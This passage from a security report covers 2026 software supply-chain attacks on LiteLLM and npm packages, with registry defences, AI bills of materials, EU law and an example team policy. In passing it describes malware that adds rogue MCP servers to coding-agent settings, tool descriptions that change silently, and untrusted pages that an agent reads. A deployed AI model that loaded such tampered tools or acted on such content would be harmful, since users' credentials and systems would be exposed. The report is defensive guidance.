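6. **Review what each credential did** between the theft and its revocation, and remove any accounts, keys or workflows that the thief added.

The list in step 2 is longer than most engineers expect. Okta's *litellm supply chain attack an explainer for identity pros* describes what the March malware collected, including environment variables, SSH and Git keys, pipeline secrets, cloud and database credentials, Kubernetes secrets and the private keys for encrypted connections. The October malware also took saved browser logins and cookies, and the sign-in files of coding agents such as Claude and Codex. A browser cookie can keep a session open after its owner changes the password, so the engineers also need to end active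 sessions.

If the machine ran the gateway, the list includes every provider key in the gateway's database, because the October malware, The Vanguard USA reports, queried the table that holds them. The variable that encrypts this table is also exposed. Engineers can't change it without losing the stored entries, but they can set up a new gateway with an empty database, a new variable and new provider keys.

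Revoking everything before issuing replacements causes an outage, because the assistant would stop answering customers until it had a new model key. If a key only authorizes model calls, leaving it active for a few more minutes risks some money but no other secrets, so the engineers could reasonably issue the new one first. They shouldn't do this for a token that can read other credentials.

LiteLLM was stricter in October. It removed everyone from its GitHub organisation except one trusted account, and assumed the attacker had every token the company owned. It then began revoking all of them, including those its investigators didn't think the attacker could have reached. A week after replacing its image-signing key, it published the new key's fingerprint so users could recognise the key.

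People tend to skip the fifth step because the work seems finished. One harmless request with the master key that LiteLLM exposed in May would have shown that it still worked, 136 days before the attacker used it. The organisations Beaumont described apparently made the same mistake, since they announced that they had replaced every key while some old ones still gave access to accounts.

The engineers can rehearse the procedure with test credentials and time it. If they take a day to find every key on one laptop, the October thief would have acted many hours before they finished. Keeping the list up to date, including who can revoke each key, removes most of that delay.

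## Registry rules, inventories and law

The four engineers can revoke their own keys, but they can't withdraw another company's release or change what npm does during an install. Other people control those parts of each trust path, and some of them can protect thousands of teams with one change.

### Who can act

| Who | What they can see | What they can change | What it costs them |
|---|---|---|---|
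| Maintainers | Their own source code, releases and account holders | How releases go out, and which old credentials still work | Time, often unpaid |
| Registries | Every upload, but not what a release does on users' machines | The rules for every package at once | Staff, and complaints when old packages stop working |
| Makers of coding agents | How their program runs commands and loads add-ons | The default sandbox, and what happens when a tool's description changes | Broken add-ons and more approval requests |
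| Organisations that install | Their own machines, logs and secrets | Versions, network access and the credentials a component can reach | Engineers' time and later updates |
| Governments | What companies report, usually after the damage | Legal duties for companies that sell software | Years of drafting, and compliance work for the companies |

A registry or agent maker has to change a default only once, whereas every installing organisation has to follow advice separately. For example, an agent maker could stop running commands through a shell and ship that change to all its users in one update. But only LiteLLM could have moved its publishing credential away from its security scanner, because nobody else controlled the pipeline that held both.

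### New rules at the registries

PyPI introduced trusted publishing in 2023. npm and crates.io, the Rust registry, followed in July 2025, according to a blog post by Robert. Expert Insights reports that crates.io added a "Trusted Publishing Only" mode in January 2026 that blocks token uploads to a package. A rule like this would have blocked the March upload of LiteLLM if the company had already moved to trusted publishing.

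GitHub, which runs npm, made two changes to it on 18 February (*npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*, 2026). Maintainers can now set up trusted publishing for many packages at once, and developers can tell npm to refuse Git dependencies, which npm fetches from a code repository instead of the registry. A malicious Git dependency can include a settings file that makes npm run the attacker's program in place of Git, even if the developer has switched off install scripts.

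Larger changes came with npm 12, which was generally released on 8 July, according to Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026). The Hacker News' *npm 12 disables install scripts* (2026) reports that npm 12 runs install scripts, compiles native code and fetches Git dependencies only if the developer allows it. The release also begins to phase out the tokens that let maintainers skip two-factor authentication.

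These defaults would have blocked both routes used in the May AntV attack, the preinstall hook and the Git dependency. But the Tensorlake attacker relied on a preinstall hook in October, about three months after npm 12 was released. Many developers and pipelines were probably still running older versions, which don't have the new defaults.

On 3 September, GitHub announced changes for publishers in *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). A pipeline can stage a release by uploading files that nobody can install until a person approves them. The approval button stays disabled until npm has scanned the package for malware. A package can now also have several trusted-publishing configurations, for example one for stable releases and one for test versions.

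GitHub recommends that every configuration permit only staging. npm accepts a release that matches any one configuration, so a maintainer who adds a staging-only configuration but forgets an old one that allows direct publishing is no better protected. Staging would probably have stopped the TanStack worm, which could use the pipeline's identity but had no maintainer's login. It would have been less effective against an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account and could also approve the release.

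npm also gained a minimum release age, its version of a cooldown. Socket's *npm introduces minimumReleaseAge and bulk OIDC configuration* (2026) reported the setting on 26 February, so the April date that Expert Insights gives must be too late. Robert points out that npm leaves the setting off by default, whereas version 11 of pnpm, a rival installer, makes everyone wait 24 hours. A 24-hour wait would have outlasted the malicious LiteLLM, Nx and Cline releases, but not the PyTorch package.

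### Editor tasks and agent settings

Attackers have used routes that these rules don't cover. The security company Intel 471 reviewed ten months of attacks up to June 2026, and Expert Insights summarises its findings:

- In March, attackers deceived the lead maintainer of Axios, a popular library for web requests, and used the stolen credentials to publish by hand.
- In May, a malicious release of the node-ipc package ran when an application loaded it, with no install script.
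- In June, one group of hijacked npm packages contained a VS Code task that ran when a developer opened the package's folder as a trusted project.
- Also in June, the malware toolkit Miasma moved its code into the file that controls native compilation, which scanners often skip. npm 12 closed this route a month later.

During the same period, the SANDWORM_MODE worm added rogue MCP servers to the settings of three coding tools. Intel 471 expects more attacks of this kind as agents gain access to repositories and credentials.

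The dates don't show that registry rules pushed attackers toward agents. SANDWORM_MODE appeared in February, five months before npm 12, and the Nx malware was already using coding assistants in August 2025. Expert Insights doesn't count attacks by route, so it is unclear whether install-script attacks fell as the others rose. Tensorlake's malware used both a preinstall hook and agent settings, which suggests that attackers are adding new routes while keeping the old ones. Teams therefore still need install-time controls as well as reviews of the settings files in their repositories.

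### What an inventory contains

After an attack, an organisation has to find out which of its systems contain the bad version. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of a program's components. It usually gives each component's name, version, supplier and hash, and the component that required it. An organisation with an up-to-date SBOM for each product can look for `litellm 1.82.8` in one search.

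The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a security law for software and connected devices, will require manufacturers to keep a list of the software components in their products from 11 December 2027. The list must cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies", and manufacturers don't have to publish it. That minimum is too low to reveal the attacks of 2026. For example, a project that received the malicious gateway through an agent framework would have needed to list only the framework.

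An AI bill of materials adds the parts that a package list leaves out. For the engineers' assistant and coding agent, it would need at least these entries:

| Entry | What to record | How it can change without a new build |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Registry name, commit hash, file hashes, and any repository that supplies loading code | A program that loads by name gets a newer version |
| Datasets | Source, version and file hashes | The publisher replaces the files |
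| Tools | The MCP server's package hash or network address, and a hash of every tool description | The operator of a remote server edits it |
| Prompts | The assistant's standing instructions, the text of each skill and the model's chat template | An engineer edits a skill, or the agent fetches a web page |

Datasets belong in the inventory even if a team trains no models, because opening a dataset can run code, as the intrusion at Hugging Face showed.

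A program usually makes the inventory during the build, from the files on the build machine. It can't list a remote MCP server, which has no files there, or a local server that an agent starts weeks later with a single command. An inventory also goes out of date quickly. At the rate of change that Bharti measured in the official MCP registry, a team with four servers has about a 68 percent chance that at least one entry is outdated after three months (1 − 0.75⁴, if changes are independent).

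The agent's host program is better placed to keep the second half of the list. In each session it could record the hashes of the tool descriptions it receives, the model version and the available skills, and an engineer could then compare that record with the approved list. Neither list detects malware by itself, because a malicious release gets an entry like any other.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires now

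Most of the act applies from December 2027, but its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on sale. Manufacturers, meaning whoever sells a covered product in the EU, must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect the product's security. An incident counts as severe if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a user's systems, so a poisoned release would qualify.

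The deadlines run from the moment the manufacturer becomes aware of the event:

1. It sends an early warning within 24 hours.
2. It sends a fuller notification within 72 hours.
3. It sends a final report within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the second notification for a severe incident.

*Frequently Asked Questions* from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, explains that manufacturers file once, on a platform the agency runs. The report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, which passes it to other countries where the product is available. The platform has no API yet, so someone has to fill in a web form. It also doesn't yet accept voluntary reports from users or volunteers who have no duty to report an attack.

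These deadlines are too long to stop thieves from using stolen keys. A manufacturer could lawfully have sent its first warning almost 20 hours after the October thief began testing AWS credentials. The manufacturer must also tell affected users, but the act sets no deadline in hours for that. If the manufacturer doesn't tell them in time, the response team may do so itself. Reports can still help the authorities connect attacks on different companies, and under the act a report does not by itself increase the reporter's liability.

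If some of the four engineers' customers are in the EU, the act may apply to them because they publish a client library that customers install. A service that runs only on the company's servers normally falls outside the act, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the European Commission adopted in July. The library is free, but free software can count as commercial if its maker uses it to earn money from something else, and the company uses the library to sell its assistant. If the act covers the library, it probably covers the assistant too, because the library can't work without it.

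Orrick reports that the Commission considers a manufacturer's build pipeline an internal system, not part of the product. A pipeline like LiteLLM's in March would therefore not be checked as a component. The company would still be responsible for a product compromised through the pipeline, and would have to report the incident.

When the full act applies, manufacturers will also have to carry out due diligence on outside components. The act's preamble suggests checking that a component carries the EU's conformity mark, gets regular security updates and has no flaws listed in public databases, or else running additional tests. LiteLLM's gateway could have passed the update and database checks on the morning of 24 March, because the malware had only just been released. Of these measures, only additional tests offer much protection against a new malicious release.

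The act also requires manufacturers, where applicable, to install security updates automatically by default, but automatic updates delivered the altered Amazon Q extension in 2025. The act allows an "appropriate timeframe" for installation, which seems to permit a short cooldown, but a manufacturer would have to justify the delay in its risk assessment.

### Open-source projects under the act

The act doesn't cover volunteers who publish free software without earning money from it, or anyone who contributes code to a project they don't control. A registry doesn't become a distributor just by hosting packages. According to Orrick, a donation link doesn't make a project commercial, even if donations exceed its costs, unless users in effect have to donate to get the software.

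The act creates a category between volunteers and manufacturers called open-source software stewards. Stewards are organisations, such as foundations, that give lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. They must have a written security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain incidents. The European Commission notes that stewards can't receive administrative fines.

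Orrick explains that a company offering both free and paid versions of its software is a steward for the free one. This matters for LiteLLM, which sells an enterprise edition of its open-source gateway. Its malicious October release appeared 40 days after the reporting duties began, but ENISA says the stewards' duties start on 11 December 2027. The company may therefore have had no duty to report the attack for the free package, although a paid product containing the same code could have triggered one. After that date, the company would probably have to report such an attack for the free version too, because it hit the systems used to build the gateway.

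### Other rules and guidance

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. According to the Open Source Initiative's *EU AI Act and CRA*, the duties for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025 and enforcement starts on 2 August 2026. Article 55 applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not to teams that call their models. It doesn't mention pipelines, packages or agent tools, though a company could hardly protect its model without securing its pipelines.

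American guidance is more specific but mostly voluntary. The Secure Software Development Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends separating the environments used to build and test software and collecting provenance data for software components. NIST added a supplement for generative AI in 2024. In January 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation issued a non-binding request for public advice on securing AI agents.

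OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, covers agent tools most directly. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (December 2025) lists the agentic supply chain as a separate risk.

| Document | Whom it binds | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers selling in the EU; stewards more lightly | Components, open-source software and package managers |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The model and its physical infrastructure |
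| NIST's framework and 2024 supplement | Nobody, unless a contract requires it | Outside components and build environments |
| OWASP's list for agents | Nobody | Agent tools and other parts that an agent loads |

The legally binding documents are the vaguest about agents. The Cyber Resilience Act dates from October 2024, a month before Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and its wording is deliberately technology-neutral. Under the Act, an MCP server that a company sells for installation would normally count as a product, but a skill that a stranger shares for free on ClawHub would not.

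### Duties or money for maintainers

People who favour legal duties for maintainers can point to packages such as keyv, where so many users depended on one GitHub account that its security became a public concern. Carelessness also contributed to several attacks. Trivy and LiteLLM, for example, left old credentials working.

But both of those projects have companies behind them, and a company can assign staff to the work. A volunteer who faces a legal duty can quit, which leaves users with a package that nobody maintains. A legal duty also doesn't give a project a second person who can withdraw a bad release in the middle of the night.

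PyPI reports that Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security, supports the posts of Mike Fiedler and Seth Larson, who worked with LiteLLM and Telnyx after the March attacks. Two posts is a small number for a registry of PyPI's size. The Eclipse Foundation coordinates an EU-funded project that builds free tools for small firms and open-source projects, including one for making bills of materials. A funded maintainer may still keep an old token, so a funder could make its grants conditional on trusted publishing and a second account holder.

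The Cyber Resilience Act places most duties on the companies that profit, which seems the right division. It also requires manufacturers who find a flaw in an open-source component to report it to the maintainer and share any fix they write. This helps the maintainer, who still has to review the fix. Many of those affected don't know the rules yet. CyberMaterial's *Open source community unprepared* cites a survey by the Open Source Security Foundation in which 66 percent of respondents were unfamiliar or only slightly familiar with the act, and 41 percent of organisations hadn't worked out whether it applied to them.

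A related dispute concerns who vouches for publishers. According to its March report, PyPI accepts identities for trusted publishing from four services: GitHub, GitLab, Google Cloud Build and ActiveState. A maintainer who builds elsewhere has to keep publishing with a token or switch to one of these services. GitHub's position is especially strong because it hosts the source, runs the build, issues the identity and operates npm. A serious flaw in its identity service could let an attacker publish thousands of packages at once, and a maintainer locked out of GitHub could lose the usual way to release a fix.

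So far the evidence favours relying on these services. The attackers of 2026 repeatedly used tokens copied from laptops and runners, and the earlier sections describe no forged GitHub identity. In the attacks on TanStack and Red Hat, GitHub issued a genuine identity to a pipeline that the attacker controlled. Accepting more services would limit the damage if one failed, but a small service might be easier to attack. Registries can also keep a fallback that needs no outside service, such as a manual upload by a maintainer with a hardware key.

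### A policy for the four engineers

In this example, the engineers are Amina, Jonas, Petra and Luis. Their one-page policy takes effect on Monday, 4 January 2027. Every trust path has one owner, who is responsible for the rule, and a deputy who can act when the owner is away. A colleague must be able to check the evidence without asking the owner.

| Trust path | Owner | Rule | Evidence | Next review |
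|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway and its dependencies | Amina | Install only from the lock file, after a three-day cooldown | History of the lock file, with test results for each change | 1 February 2027 |
| Open model | Jonas | Load the safetensors copy from the team's own storage, with no custom code | Commit hash and file hashes | 5 April 2027 |
| Release pipeline | Petra | Publish from a separate job without a stored token, after approval by a second engineer with a hardware key | Release log and a monthly copy of the GitHub and PyPI settings | 1 February 2027 |
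| MCP server | Luis | Pin the package, limit its token to the issue tracker, and stop if a tool description changes | Approved descriptions with their hashes | 5 April 2027 |
| Skills, editor extensions and settings files | Luis | Keep skills and settings in the repository, require a second reader, and turn off automatic extension updates | Review history and a list of installed extensions | 5 April 2027 |
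| Issues and web pages that the agent reads | Jonas | Read them only in sessions without secrets or open network access | Weekly results of the sandbox script | 1 February 2027 |

The engineers also need someone to manage the response to a theft. Petra keeps a list of credentials and who can revoke each one, and the team rehearses revoking them every April. Amina prepares the EU report in advance, including the name of the right national response team, so nobody has to look it up during the first 24 hours. She reviews the legal duties on 6 September 2027, three months before the rest of the act applies.

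The policy takes the team only about five hours a month in total, if the weekly lock-file update takes half an hour, the sandbox script five minutes, the monthly settings check an hour and the quarterly agent tests half a day. An update with many changed packages would take longer.

Exceptions need as much care as the rules. LiteLLM had relaxed its office-laptop rule in the week of the October attack. If Amina wants to skip the installer's three-day cooldown for an urgent gateway fix, she should be able to do so within minutes. She writes down the exact version and the reason, and Jonas approves the exception. It covers only that version and expires at the end of the day.
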